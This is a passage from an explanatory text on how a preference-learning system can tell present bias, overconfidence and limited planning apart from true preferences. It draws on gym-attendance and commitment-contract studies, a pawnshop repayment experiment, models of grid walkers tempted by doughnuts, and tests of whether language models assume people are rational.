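If she is present-biased, the flat fee is slightly better for her than paying $10 a visit, even though she goes less than half as often as she planned. Paying at the door would cut her visits from 4.17 to 1.67 a month. The flat fee costs her $63 a month more than those 1.67 visits would, but the extra 2.5 visits are worth about $26 each after subtracting the effort. The visits she planned but skips would be worth another $57 a month to her, so the learner should look for ways to get her to the gym.

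If she misjudged her workload, she already goes as often as she should. She needs a pass, and encouragement to exercise would only annoy her.

A learner that can't tell whether the member is present-biased or misjudged her workload can still compare the costs of being wrong. Recommending a pass would cost her $2.50 a month if she is present-biased, while recommending the flat fee would cost her about $44 a month if she misjudged her workload. The flat fee is therefore the better recommendation only if the learner is at least about 95% sure that she is present-biased. Pushing her to go more often is riskier. If she only misjudged her workload, making 9.5 visits would leave her about $130 a month worse off, because she would be going on days when the effort was as high as $87.

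The flat fee's narrow advantage also depends on the assumption that the $10 feels as immediate as the effort. If the gym billed her card at the end of the month and she discounted that payment like any other future cost, she would make about three visits and gain $67 by paying per visit. A pass would then be the better choice under all three assumptions.

### Breaking the tie

A learner could separate present bias from a false belief about effort by varying when money is paid. If the gym paid a member $7 in cash at the door for each visit, a present-biased member on the flat fee would make about 5.9 visits a month, because she gives immediate money its full weight, while a member who had misjudged her workload would make 4.9. If the gym sent the money a month later, both would make 4.9.

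Another way is to tell her what she has done so far. In *Why Do We Procrastinate?*, Breig, Gibson and Shrader (2020) had students divide ten dull computer tasks between Monday evening and Wednesday evening. They chose on Monday morning and could choose again that evening, just before starting. They could also accept extra tasks to make it more likely that the morning choice would count. A week later, the researchers reminded half of the students how their choices had changed.

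A present-biased student already knows how busy her Mondays are. Learning about her bias doesn't make the work less unpleasant that evening, so we would expect her to keep putting it off, but she has a new reason to commit herself in advance. We would expect a student who had been too optimistic about her free time to plan more realistically. The information had both effects on students who had put work off in the first week. They put off less work and became more willing to pay for commitment.

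Breig and colleagues classified 39% of the students who changed their allocation as over-optimistic, 25% as present-biased and 21% as both, while the other 15% fitted neither explanation. Only about 15% of the 209 students in the main sample put work off in the first week, so these percentages are based on a few dozen people at most. They are still a good reason for a learner not to assume that everyone who falls short of a plan has the same problem.

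A gym could run a similar test by showing the member her attendance record. If she misjudged her workload, she should switch to a pass. If she is present-biased, she should keep the flat fee and be willing to pay up to $57 a month for something that reliably gets her to the gym.

Asking about commitment before she has seen the record is much less informative, because a naive person sees no need to commit herself. Acland and Levy (2014), in *Naiveté, Projection Bias, and Habit Formation in Gym Attendance*, studied 111 students and staff at Berkeley who did not go to a gym regularly. They predicted their visits for particular weeks and put a cash value on vouchers that would pay them $1 to $7 a visit. Their early predictions were 2.5 to 5.5 times too high. Within the β and β̂ model, such overprediction rules out both a person without present bias and a fully sophisticated one. Yet on average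 they placed no extra value on the vouchers as an incentive to exercise, unlike the Midwestern gym members that Carrera and colleagues studied. Acland and Levy take this lack of extra value as further evidence of naivety, but people who had only overestimated their free time would have valued the vouchers the same way.

There was some sign of that too. Participants' predictions for the same weeks fell by about 0.7 visits a week over the first month or so of the experiment, perhaps because they had begun the semester expecting more free time than they got. But even the later predictions were two to four times too high.

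### Monthly or annual?

The member also has to decide how long to commit for. At $80 a month, a year on the monthly contract costs $960, and an annual contract at ten times the monthly fee costs $800. Suppose she will either stay for the whole year or quit after three months, and let q be her chance of quitting. If she cancels promptly, the monthly contract costs her

960 × (1 − q) + 240 × q

on average, which is less than $800 if q is above 22%. If she cancels 2.31 months late, as the New England members did on average, quitting costs her $425 instead of $240, and q has to be above 30%.

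A learner that assumes a gym member cancels promptly will infer from her choice of a monthly contract that she thought she had more than a 22% chance of quitting. She may well have thought so and still have chosen badly, because she may cancel late. With a 25% chance of quitting, she expects the monthly contract to save her $20 over the year, but if she cancels late, it costs her $26 more than the annual contract.

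The monthly contract isn't an obvious mistake, though. In New England it was cheaper for members whose contracts ended within nine months, even if they cancelled late.

### Three readings of the monthly contract

The three explanations for choosing a monthly contract lead to different predictions about what the member will say and do.

| Observation | Her job might move | She knows she may stop going | She is overconfident about cancelling |
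|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast at sign-up | Steady visits unless she moves | Visits that tail off | Prompt cancellation, and often too many visits |
| Cancellation date | Around the time of the move | Soon after her last visit | Months after her last visit |
| Reminder that she is still paying | No effect | Little effect | She cancels if she had forgotten |
| Demand for commitment | None | She may pay for an incentive to go | None until she sees her record |

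The member whose job might move and the member who knows she may stop going both make accurate forecasts and cancel on time, so a learner that looks only at cancellation delays can't tell them apart. Offering them a paid commitment to exercise might reveal the difference, because someone who expects her willpower to fail has a reason to pay for an incentive, while someone who expects to change cities doesn't. The offer won't identify a person who expects to get bored with the gym and doesn't mind.

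The learner needs the dates of the last visit and the cancellation to tell the possible mover from the overconfident member. A long gap between the two is not conclusive, since some people keep paying in case they come back. This matters less in the New England records, because DellaVigna and Malmendier measured the gap only for members who had paid no joining fee and could expect to rejoin cheaply.

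The overconfident member and the one who knows she may stop going differ in their forecasts. The learner could ask a member at sign-up how many months she expects to keep paying after her last visit, then compare her answer with what happens.

A reminder about the contract helps to show why an overconfident member is slow to cancel. If she had forgotten about it, she should cancel soon after the message arrives. If she is procrastinating, she already knows that she is paying, and may put off cancelling for another week. *Effective Reminders* (Calzolari and Nardotto, 2017) found that a simple weekly message substantially increased gym attendance. People responded within hours each time, which suggests that they had not been thinking about the gym. However, the messages prompted people to exercise, and a member who forgets to exercise won't necessarily forget to cancel.

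Replacing a payment card is a stronger prompt. *Netflix and bill* (Harford, 2023) reports that the share of subscribers who cancel in a month rises from 2% to at least 8% when their card changes. But the increase doesn't show whether these people had forgotten the subscription or had found cancelling too much trouble, so Einav and colleagues had to model both.

For some decisions, it hardly matters whether members keep paying because of inattention or because cancelling is a nuisance. Einav and colleagues estimated the effect of requiring sellers to ask customers every six months whether they wanted to continue, and to end the subscription of anyone who didn't reply. The extra revenue that sellers earn from inertia would fall by 45% if the cause is inattention and by 48% if it is the nuisance of cancelling. The cause matters more for a one-click cancel button, which would do little for a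 member who has forgotten that she is still paying.

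## Gym members who paid to bind themselves

Carrera and colleagues' experiment at the Midwestern gym suggests that accepting a commitment contract is much weaker evidence than it seems that people know about their own self-control problems. A smoker who signs a contract that fines her for every cigarette gives a learner some evidence that she wants to quit, because someone who always does what she prefers has no reason to sign. Economists have therefore often treated demand for such contracts as proof that people know they have self-control problems. Carrera and colleagues counted 33 studies that offered people these contracts, in areas such as saving, health and work.

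### Who should want a commitment contract

Suppose a gym visit tomorrow will require $10 worth of effort from a member and give her $15 worth of better health later. Today she wants to go. But if β = 0.5, the health benefit will feel like only $7.50 tomorrow, while the effort will still feel like $10, so she will stay at home. A sophisticated member foresees this and would welcome a contract that fines her $6 next month for staying at home. Avoiding the fine and improving her health will together feel like $10.50, which is more than the $10 of effort, so she will go. She never pays the fine and gains $5 from the visit, so she should be willing to pay up to $5 for the contract.

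A member without present bias has no use for the contract because she would go to the gym anyway. A fully naive member won't pay for it either, since she is sure that she will go.

A partially naive member can do worse than any of them. If she believes her present bias is 0.6 when it is really 0.5, she expects a fine of $2 to be enough, since 0.6 × $17 is $10.20. On the day, the health benefit and the fine together feel like only $8.50, so she stays at home and pays the $2. Carrera and colleagues cite a 2009 paper by Heidhues and Kőszegi for the general point that people who underestimate their bias can harm themselves by choosing commitments that are too weak.

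All this assumes that the member knows how much effort the visit will take. The gym member in the previous section didn't know, because her effort could be anything from $0 to $120. Suppose she is sophisticated, with β and β̂ both 0.44. If a contract made her go every day, the average visit would take $60 of effort and bring a benefit of $38.

A fine does not solve the problem. A $10 fine for each missed day would raise her visits from 4.2 to about 5.3 a month. The extra visits would be worth about $21 a month to her after subtracting the effort, but she would pay $247 in fines.

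Carrera and colleagues derive a simple condition for this kind of case. If the effort is equally likely to be anything from zero to a maximum M, a person wants a commitment contract only if

b × (2 − β̂) ≥ M

where b is the benefit of going. With M at $120 and β̂ at 0.44, b would have to be at least $77. Someone with β̂ = 0.8 would want a contract only if going were worthwhile on at least five days in six. When her days are less predictable than that, becoming more aware of her bias should make her less willing to risk a fine, because she expects to miss more days and pay more often.

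### Contracts to go more and contracts to go less

In the Midwestern experiment, members chose between $80 for certain and $80 paid only if they went to the gym at least 12 times in the next four weeks. Most members also made this choice for targets of 8 and 16 visits. The conditional option could never pay more than the certain one, yet 64% chose it for 8 visits, 49% for 12 and 32% for 16.

Carrera and colleagues gave the 12-visit incentive to randomly chosen members. It added 3.5 visits among those who had wanted the contract and 4.0 among those who had not.

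The high demand for these contracts and their large effect are weaker evidence that members knew they needed help than they would usually be, because many members also accepted contracts to go to the gym less. The researchers offered a choice between $80 for certain and $80 only if the member stayed below a target, and between 27% and 34% chose the conditional payment, depending on the target. Nearly half of those who took a contract to go more also took the contract to go less with the same target, though a person is unlikely to want to bind herself to do both. Members who accepted one kind of contract were more likely than others to accept the other.

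Carelessness doesn't explain the demand for contracts to go less. Only 3.5% of members failed an attention check, and excluding everyone who failed any of the checks only reduced demand from 31% to 30%. Members don't seem to have misread the offers either, since those who expected to visit frequently thought they would probably meet a minimum and exceed a maximum. They also weren't just collecting easy money, since members who expected to exceed the maximum by two or four visits were nearly as likely as the rest to accept the contract.

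Carrera and colleagues think that people find such contracts hard to value and make mistakes, and that some like to say yes or assume that a researcher must be offering something good. Mistakes can inflate demand even if people who want the contract and people who don't are equally likely to make them. Suppose 5% of people want a contract and 10% of each group choose the wrong option. Then 14% of people will accept the contract, and about two thirds of them won't want it.

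A Boltzmann learner allows for mistakes, but it needs an estimate of how common they are. Offering gym members contracts to go less often helps to measure this. But it doesn't reliably identify the members who really wanted commitment, since those who accepted only the contract to go more often did not value incentives to exercise any more highly than other members did.

Making members more aware of their bias reduced demand for the contracts to go more. In the first wave, half of the members saw a graph of their past visits, which had no effect on their forecasts. In later waves, the members shown the graph also had to estimate their average from it, and the researchers told them that earlier participants had overestimated their attendance by four visits over four weeks. These members forecast fewer visits and became less willing to accept the contracts. But Breig and colleagues' students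 became more willing to pay for commitment when they learned that they had put work off, perhaps because ten computer tasks are easier to predict than a month of gym visits.

Choosing a commitment contract may be a better indicator of a self-control problem once people have practice with such contracts. Carrera and colleagues cite an experiment by Kaur, Kremer and Mullainathan in which data-entry workers who chose commitment contracts tended to show signs of a self-control problem, but only after they had used the contracts repeatedly.

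### Measuring β and β̂ another way

For the gym member in the previous section, forecasts and visits determined only the ratio of β to β̂. Carrera and colleagues separated the two by also asking members how much they would pay for an incentive to go.

Suppose a member expects to make 8 visits, and the researchers offer to raise her payment by $1 a visit. She would earn $8 more on the visits she already expected to make, and the raise would also lead to a few extra visits. If she has no self-control problem, the extra visits add almost nothing to the value of the offer, because they fall on days when she hardly minded whether she went. If she expects to be present-biased, they add more, because they are visits she wanted to make but expected to skip.

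With a health benefit of b and a payment of p that arrives later, she expects to go whenever the effort is below β̂ × (b + p). A visit at that limit brings her b + p, so she gains (1 − β̂) × (b + p) from it. The value of a $1 raise is therefore approximately

forecast visits + (1 − β̂) × (b + p) × extra visits expected

On average, members valued a $1 raise at $1.20 more than their forecasts alone would justify, and expected it to produce 0.67 extra visits, which gives the $1.78 a visit mentioned earlier. Calculating β̂ also requires b, the health benefit of a visit. Present bias affects only what comes later, so if a later fine cancelled that benefit, members' forecasts would match their actual visits. Carrera and colleagues fitted curves to forecasts and visits, extended them to the point where they meet, and so estimated b at $9.66. The payments in these comparisons averaged a little under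 $5, so b + p was about $14.40. Dividing $1.78 by $14.40 gives 1 − β̂ = 0.12, so β̂ is about 0.88.

β then follows from how far visits fell short of forecasts. Carrera and colleagues assume that small efforts are common and large ones increasingly rare, so that the share of days a member misses is

exp(−λ × β × (b + p))

where λ is larger if going usually takes less effort. Her forecast follows the same formula with β̂ in place of β. Without payment, members expected to miss 59% of days and missed 74%. The logarithms of these shares are −0.53 and −0.30, which makes β about 0.56 of β̂. With a $7 payment, it is 0.64 of β̂. Multiplying 0.88 by 0.6 gives a β of 0.53.

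This rough calculation comes close to the published estimates of 0.55 for β and 0.84 for β̂, which come from fitting all the data together. A different assumption about effort gave 0.51 and 0.82. The information about past visits lowered β̂ from 0.86 to 0.78 but left the estimates of β and b almost unchanged. Correcting members' forecasts also made them value incentives more, which should not have happened if they had only been too optimistic about their free time.

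### Whether the contracts helped

Carrera and colleagues used these estimates to calculate whether the contracts left members better off, judged by members' long-run preferences. Compared with taking the certain $80, those who chose the 12-visit contract lost $18.69 on average. The average loss was $7.91 for the 8-visit contract and $10.51 for the 16-visit contract.

The main reason is that about 35% of the members who had wanted the contract missed their target and so got nothing. A target also encourages procrastination, since members can put off going in the first weeks and then have to catch up on inconvenient days. A learner that gave members the contract they asked for would therefore have left them worse off on average.

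Offering the 12-visit contract raised average attendance by 1.22 visits over four weeks. Paying everyone $1.90 a visit would have raised it by the same amount and produced a gain of $4.39 a person, counting health benefits and effort but ignoring who pays whom. The best flat payment, $7.54 a visit, would have produced a gain of $9.36 a person. The contracts produced only a modest gain on this measure. These results come from one gym, and a better-designed contract or a larger sum might do more good.

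### Changing one's mind without a self-control problem

People can also reverse their choices because they can't see the future clearly. *Myopia and Discounting* (Gabaix and Laibson, 2017) gives the example of a driver who spots a pothole in the distance. Swerving now would make her worse off by 2 units, and hitting the pothole by 4. But most potholes are small and this one is hard to make out, so she puts the damage at 1.3 and drives on. She cares about the damage as much as she should, but underestimates it.

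In their model, a perfectly patient person has to imagine how good a future event will be. What she imagines is right on average but noisy, and the variance of the noise grows in proportion to the delay. So she sensibly moves her estimate towards what such events are usually worth. If that is zero, then on average she values an event t days away at its true value multiplied by

1 / (1 + m × t)

Here m is the variance of the noise that each day of delay adds, divided by the variance of the events' true values. (Gabaix and Laibson call this ratio α.) This is hyperbolic discounting, although the person has no preference for having things sooner.

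Suppose m is 0.2, and she can choose between an evening out worth 100 tonight and one worth 110 tomorrow. On average she values tomorrow's at 110/1.2, or 91.7, so she tends to go out tonight. If both evenings are a month further off, she values them on average at 14.3 and 15.3, so she tends to choose the later one. A present-biased person's choice reverses in the same way.

However, this person doesn't want a commitment contract, because she expects to know more later and would rather wait to decide. Someone with naive present bias wouldn't want one either, but a learner should advise her differently. A penalty wouldn't help her, but better information about the future would make her more patient. Time to think should help too. Gabaix and Laibson cite an experiment by Imas, Kuhn and Mironova in which people who had an hour to consider how to spread out a task chose more patiently. Noisy foresight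 alone can't explain the Midwestern gym members, because they were willing to pay for incentives to change their own behaviour.

In *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer*, Cofone (2026) tried to separate temptation from uncertainty by charging for both commitment and flexibility. In an online experiment, 357 people could have a $5 coffee voucher, or a $7 one if they let a website publish their name and favourite drink. They could choose at once or wait a week for more information about the website. When choosing at once cost $1, 10% paid it to lock in the private voucher. When waiting cost $1, 14% paid to wait. Cofone concludes that uncertainty matters more than temptation, but only 12 and 17 people paid, and the difference could easily be due to chance. Many more people waited when choosing at once cost $1, but waiting also got them a voucher worth $1 more.

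### Borrowers who turned down a repayment schedule

Whether someone accepts or refuses a commitment contract is only weak evidence of whether they have a self-control problem. *Structured Payment in Pawnshop Borrowing* (DiTraglia, McIntosh and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with about 4,500 customers of a Mexico City pawnbroker. Customers borrowed 70% of the value of their gold at 7% interest a month and had about three months to repay. If they failed, they lost the gold and anything they had already paid. On average, they thought they had a 92% chance of getting the gold back, but 44% of loans under the usual contract ended in default.

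The researchers designed a second contract with three monthly instalments and a 2% fee on any that were late. A computer decided each day whether a branch would offer only the usual contract, only the instalment contract, or a choice between the two. Where customers had to use instalments, the average cost of a loan fell from 942 pesos to 759, and defaults fell by 7.7 percentage points. Where customers could choose, only 11% took the instalment contract.

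The other 89% refused instalments, but on average they would have saved money with them. The average loan cost about 930 pesos when customers had a choice, 171 more than when instalments were compulsory. Customers who chose instalments had them either way, so the whole difference must come from those who refused. Dividing 171 by 0.89 gives their average saving, about 192 pesos.

There is only weak evidence that naive present bias led people to refuse a contract that would have saved them money. Among those who refused, customers whose survey answers showed present bias would have saved 87 pesos and the others 202, the opposite of what we would expect if present bias were the cause. Overconfidence explains the refusals somewhat better. Customers who had said they were certain to recover their gold would have saved 216 pesos, and the rest only 46.

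Neither difference is statistically significant, and neither trait predicted who chose instalments. The survey measured present bias with a few hypothetical questions about money, which is a poor way to detect it. Naive present bias can also cause overconfidence, because someone who wrongly expects to start repaying next week will feel sure that she will get her gold back.

Lower costs need not mean that customers were better off. DiTraglia and colleagues point out that some may have badly needed the flexibility or found the deadlines stressful. But a learner that treated every refusal as a true preference would infer that nearly nine in ten customers preferred the usual contract, and would miss a saving that many of them might have wanted.

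### Reading commitment demand

One accepted contract is weak evidence that a gym member wants commitment. Suppose that members who have no use for a contract accept it 31% of the time, the average rate for contracts to go to the gym less, and that everyone who really wants one accepts. An acceptance then multiplies the odds that a member wants commitment by about 3.2, only a little more than one cup of tea multiplied the odds that someone preferred tea. Even this overstates the evidence, because the estimates of β and β̂ were only slightly lower for members who accepted the contracts.

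A learner would do better to collect members' forecasts, their visits and the value they place on incentives. The table shows what to expect from each kind of member in the β and β̂ model if she values the offers correctly.

| Member | Forecasts too many visits | Values an incentive at more than its expected payments | Wants a fine for missed visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| No self-control problem | No | No | No |
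| Sophisticated present bias | No | Yes | Only if her days are predictable |
| Partially naive present bias | Yes | Yes | Only if she thinks her days are predictable |
| Fully naive present bias | Yes | No | No |
| Overestimates her free time | Yes | No | No |

The fully naive member and the one who overestimates her free time give the same answers throughout, so the learner would still have to vary the timing of the payments to tell them apart.

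These measurements work much better for groups than for individuals. When Carrera and colleagues calculated how much each member valued changing her own behaviour, a third of the results were negative, as though those members would have paid to exercise less. Such errors largely cancel out in an average over 1,248 people. A learner advising one member could start from the group's averages, but it would need repeated forecasts and choices from her before it could estimate her own β well.

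## A walker who passes a doughnut shop

Carrera and colleagues could ask gym members for forecasts and offer them incentives. A learner that only observes behaviour can't do either, but it can look for actions that make sense only if someone has trouble with self-control. Evans and colleagues made the first detailed attempt to build such a learner and tested it on imaginary people walking to lunch.

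### Alice and Beth

The walkers move around a small grid that has a vegetarian cafe, a noodle shop and two branches of a doughnut chain. Alice sets out along the shortest path to the cafe, but it passes one of the doughnut shops, and she stops there to eat. Her route is poor whichever food she prefers, because she never reaches the cafe and the other doughnut shop was closer to her starting point. Beth has similar preferences but reaches the cafe by a longer route that avoids the doughnut shop.

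A Boltzmann learner has to treat Alice's turn and Beth's detour as random errors. Evans and colleagues explain both with hyperbolic discounting, in which a walker multiplies the value of anything d steps away by

1 / (1 + k × d)

where a larger k means steeper discounting. With k = 1, the weights are 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. Each restaurant also has two values, one on arrival and one a step later, so a doughnut can be tempting and still be a bad idea.

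Suppose a doughnut is worth 10 on arrival and −6 a step later, while lunch at the cafe is worth 4 on arrival and 8 a step later. Without discounting, the doughnut is worth 4 in total and lunch 12. The table shows their discounted values with k = 1, from the starting point and from the junction beside the doughnut shop that Alice passes.

| Destination | Steps from start | Value at start | Steps from junction | Value at junction |
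|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearer doughnut shop | 4 | 1.00 | – | – |
| Doughnut shop on the way | 5 | 0.81 | 1 | 3.00 |
| Cafe, shortest route | 7 | 1.39 | 3 | 2.60 |
| Cafe, longer route | 9 | 1.13 | – | – |

At the start, the cafe looks best. Four steps later, the doughnut does.

The β model would not produce this reversal at the junction. It reduces the value of every reward that is not immediate by the same factor, so a doughnut one step away has no advantage over a lunch three steps away. Under hyperbolic discounting, the temptation grows as the walker approaches the shop.

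### One line of difference

To choose a step, a walker has to imagine the steps that will follow it. Evans and colleagues write the value of taking action a in place s, when that action is d steps in the future, as

EU(s, a, d) = U(s, a) / (1 + k × d) + the expected value of EU(s′, a′, d + 1)

U(s, a) is the utility of the action itself, s′ is the place it leads to, and a′ is the action the walker expects to take there. The formula is recursive, so she works through the imagined route step by step until the meal is over. She then applies the Boltzmann rule to these values, with d = 0 for the step she is about to take.

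The naive and sophisticated walkers differ only in how they predict a′. If C(s, d) is the choice a walker would make in place s using delay d, then

Naive: a′ comes from C(s′, d + 1)

Sophisticated: a′ comes from C(s′, 0)

Alice is naive. When she imagines the junction from the start of her walk, she still counts delays from the start. The doughnut is five steps away and the cafe seven, so she compares a value of 0.81 for the doughnut with 1.39 for the cafe and expects to walk on. Beth is sophisticated. She resets the delay to zero to work out what she will want at the junction, so she compares 3.00 for the doughnut with 2.60 for the cafe and predicts that she will turn aside.

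The shortest route is worth only 0.81 to Beth because it ends in a doughnut. She resets the delay only to predict her choice, and still discounts the doughnut from where she stands. The longer route is worth 1.13, so she takes it. If it were blocked, she would go straight to the nearer doughnut shop, which is worth 1.00. Evans and colleagues describe Beth the same way, and add that if she liked the cafe enough, she would correctly predict that she could resist the doughnut.

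### From the route back to the preference

The learner has to infer five things together from the route alone: how much the walker values each restaurant, what she believes about which ones are open, whether she discounts and, if so, whether she is naive or sophisticated, her k, and her α. Evans and colleagues give the learner a list of possible values for each and treat all the values on a list as equally likely at first. For every combination, the learner calculates the probability that such a walker would take the observed route, then uses Bayes' rule to work out how probable each combination is given that route.

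In the invented example, suppose the learner is given everything about Alice except the cafe's later benefit, which was set at 8. She would have gone to the nearer doughnut shop if that benefit were below 4.5, and walked past the doughnuts if it were above 10. Her route therefore implies that she values the cafe more than a doughnut, but not overwhelmingly more. Evans and colleagues' learner inferred the same about Alice, or alternatively that her choices were very noisy.

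If the noodle shop is closed, Beth may instead have made her detour because she wanted noodles, then found the shop shut and settled for the cafe. The learner can't rule this out from one walk, so it keeps both explanations. Her route suggests that she likes noodles if she probably thought the shop was open, but it is not evidence either way if she knew the shop was closed.

### Two doughnuts and one lunch

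On three walks, the same person ate at the doughnut chain twice and at the cafe once, taking Beth's long way round to reach the cafe. A learner that assumes people are time-consistent infers that she prefers doughnuts and treats the detour as noise. Evans and colleagues' learner, which allows for time inconsistency, assigned a probability of 0.59 to her preferring the cafe.

The inference can go against most of her choices because the detour is so informative. Someone who prefers doughnuts has no reason to walk further to avoid them, whereas someone who prefers the cafe might well give in to temptation twice. But a probability of 0.59 is not much better than even, and it depends on the learner's starting assumptions. It rose when Evans and colleagues assumed from the start that very noisy behaviour was less likely.

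Fifty people were also shown the three walks, and 54% of them thought the walker preferred the cafe. The paper reports a 95% margin of 7 points, but that is one standard error for a sample of 50. The 95% margin is about 14 points, so opinion may be evenly split. Even so, about half of the 50 did not simply assume that she preferred whatever she chose most often.

### How people explained the walks

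Evans and colleagues ran two more experiments to test whether people explain such routes by temptation. In one, 120 people saw either Alice's route or Beth's. They had already seen the same walker go to the cafe twice, and they knew she had accurate information about the restaurants. They then rated four explanations they were given. People who saw Alice's route gave the highest rating to her giving in to temptation, and those who saw Beth's gave it to her avoiding temptation. This is to be expected, since the earlier walks had shown that the walker liked the cafe and temptation was one of the options.

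The other experiment was harder because people saw only one walk, knew nothing about the walker's tastes or knowledge, and had to write their own explanations. Thirty-one people explained Alice's route and 40 explained Beth's. Some mentioned self-control, and one wrote of the walker on Alice's route that "the temptation was too much to fight". But false beliefs and plain preferences were more common explanations than time inconsistency. For example, the walker might not have known about the nearer doughnut shop, or might have liked the further one more.

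The learner ranked the explanations in a similar way, and the invented example shows why. If the cafe's later benefit could be anything from 0 to 40, a naive walker takes Alice's route only when that benefit is between 4.5 and 10, about 14% of the range. A walker who much prefers the second shop's doughnuts would take that route for many more values. Bayes' rule favours the explanation that works for more values, so a single lapse is seldom good evidence of weak self-control.

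For both routes, the learner and the people agreed on the three most plausible explanations. Because there were only four main categories, this means they agreed on which was least plausible.

### What the walkers can't test

The examples of Alice and Beth show that a learner can recognise a self-control problem from behaviour alone, at least when the behaviour is odd enough. Applying the method to real people would be much harder, because the learner can find only the biases that someone has built into it. If Alice turned aside because it had started to rain, the learner would have to classify her as naive, ignorant, fond of that shop or erratic.

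The calculation also grows quickly as options are added. With three kinds of restaurant, two values for each, and ten possibilities for each value, there are already a million combinations before the learner considers beliefs or discounting. A real town would require many more, because it has far more places to eat and people also go out for reasons other than food.

A more serious problem is that the walkers are fictional, so nobody can check what they really wanted. Evans and colleagues instead used human judgement as the standard, arguing that people are good at reading each other in familiar situations. The comparison shows that the learner reasons somewhat as people do, but people can be wrong about each other. Evans and colleagues name a better standard and more realistic settings as the two priorities for further work.

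A model without hyperbolic discounting can also explain the detour. *Reinforcement learning and inverse reinforcement learning with system 1 and system 2* models a similar walker on a grid with a doughnut and a kale smoothie. Her fast, impulsive system values the doughnut more by 1, while her slower system values the smoothie more by 2 but must use effort to overrule the fast one. If that effort uses up 3 units of value for each unit the fast system gives up, it outweighs the smoothie's advantage of 2, and she eats the doughnut. She will still order a smoothie for the next day, because the fast system gives much less weight to tomorrow and so takes less effort to overrule.

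This walker may also keep well away from the doughnut to avoid temptation. In Evans and colleagues' model, someone who walks past the shop without stopping has lost nothing, but in the two-system model resisting took effort, so a route without doughnuts would be better for her. The paper also finds that ordinary inverse reinforcement learning can infer such a person's goals so wrongly that it recommends changes that make her worse off.

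### People who can't plan far enough ahead

Later researchers have mostly studied limited planning instead of temptation. A 2015 workshop paper by Evans and Goodman had already modelled short-sighted people who ignore everything beyond a fixed horizon. Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues looked at people who care about distant goals but can't plan the whole way there in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (2020).

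One of Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' tasks is a maze with locked doors, single-use keys and three gems. In one example, a player wants the blue gem and uses her first key on a door that brings her closer to it. Because she didn't collect two other keys first, she can no longer reach the gem. A learner that assumes people pursue only achievable goals can't explain her choice. Their learner instead assumes that a player considers a limited number of positions, follows the best partial plan she has found, and plans again when she reaches the end of it. It correctly infers that she wanted the blue gem.

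This also accounts better for changes of mind. When a player turns back, a Boltzmann learner may treat the reversal as another random slip and keep assigning a high probability to her old goal. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues asked eight people to judge the players' goals on ten routes. Their learner's answers correlated with the average human judgement at 0.89, compared with 0.51 for a Boltzmann learner, even though the Boltzmann learner was given the routes in advance.

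The learner also did reasonably well with real players. Five people played the maze and a word puzzle. Three quarters of the way through a route, the learner ranked the correct goal first 79% of the time in the maze and 73% in the puzzle. Guessing would have been right 33% and 20% of the time. Five players is a very small sample, but the researchers could check their goals, which they couldn't do with Alice.

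Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, point out that the Boltzmann formula makes the chance of a mistake depend on how much worse the mistake is, and ignores how hard the right answer was to find. Someone might usually prefer one exit from a maze but head for another when the way to her favourite is hard to work out, even if the walk is no longer than usual. A Boltzmann learner can't explain the change, because the distances are the same. Jacob and colleagues' learner infers both what each person wants and how far ahead she searches.

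In simulated mazes, the learner predicted 44% of moves, compared with 20% for a Boltzmann version. This test favoured the learner because the simulated walkers followed the model it assumes. With real people, there was almost no improvement. The learner identified the colour a speaker was describing 84.0% of the time, against 83.9% for the Boltzmann version, and it predicted 44.2% of chess moves, against 43.8% for the best alternative.

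The estimates of how far people searched were more useful than the predictions. These estimates rose with a chess player's rating, her opponent's strength and the time she had for each move. Knowing how far a player searches could help a tutor decide what to explain, but the estimates don't test whether the algorithm can infer preferences, since all chess players can be assumed to want to win.

Memory can fail as well. Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2025), in *More Than Irrational*, model someone who looks for her phone in the wrong rooms because she has forgotten where she used it. In simulations, their learner estimated how quickly a person forgets from fewer than 100 steps. An assistant could then decide whether she needs only a reminder or has to be told what to do. They did not test the learner on people, and it must be given the layout of the world and the general form of forgetting in advance.

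These learners would help the player who wasted her key, because a hint would have corrected her plan, but Alice doesn't need directions to the cafe. Each limit a learner allows for also gives it another way to explain her route. She may have planned only a few steps ahead, or forgotten about the nearer doughnut shop until she had passed it.

### Whether language models read people this way

Language models, the systems behind chatbots, might save researchers from writing out every bias by hand, since they have learned from a vast amount of text about how people behave. *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2024) reported discouraging evidence from a test in which models predicted people's choices in 9,831 pairs of gambles. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with always taking the gamble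 with the higher average payoff, while people's real choices had a correlation of only 0.48 with that rule. GPT-4o's predictions and the real choices had a correlation of 0.61.

Liu and colleagues also asked models to infer preferences from choices. The models ranked 47 decisions by how strongly each one showed a liking for a particular sweet. For example, picking that sweet over two others together is stronger evidence than picking it over one. GPT-4o's ranking had a correlation of 0.97 with people's ranking, because people, like the model, assume that others choose rationally.

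This is a problem for anyone who uses human judgement to test a preference learner, because a language model could agree with human judges almost perfectly and share their mistake. Evans and colleagues' judges did cite temptation, but the routes they saw made little sense otherwise, whereas a smoker's daily cigarette doesn't look odd in that way.

Newer models still tend to choose more rationally than people do. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) found that models that reason before answering maximise expected gains unless told otherwise. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026), a standard model of risky choice fitted GPT-5.1's decisions almost perfectly when the odds were stated, with a correlation of 1.00, compared with 0.67 for people. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) used language models in place of participants in business experiments. The models reproduced the expected biases and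 on average appeared more rational than people, but not in every case. In one forecasting task where the right response to random fluctuations was 0, people's response was 0.59 and the models' ranged from about 0.15 to 0.40. When conditions were unstable and the right response was 0.94, people were closer at 0.89, while the models' responses ranged from about 0.26 to 0.71.

Language models can also make the same choices as people for different reasons. Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026), in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, gave 12 models choices between a standard product and a better, more expensive one. On average, the models were more than twice as likely to pick the better one when the purchase sounded like a treat instead of a practical errand. People shift in the same direction, and according to a leading theory, this is because a treat makes them focus more on quality and less on price.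 Only 26% of the combinations of model and wording that Sun and colleagues could analyse showed both changes. A learner that used such a model to simulate people might predict their choices correctly but be wrong about how they would respond to a price cut.

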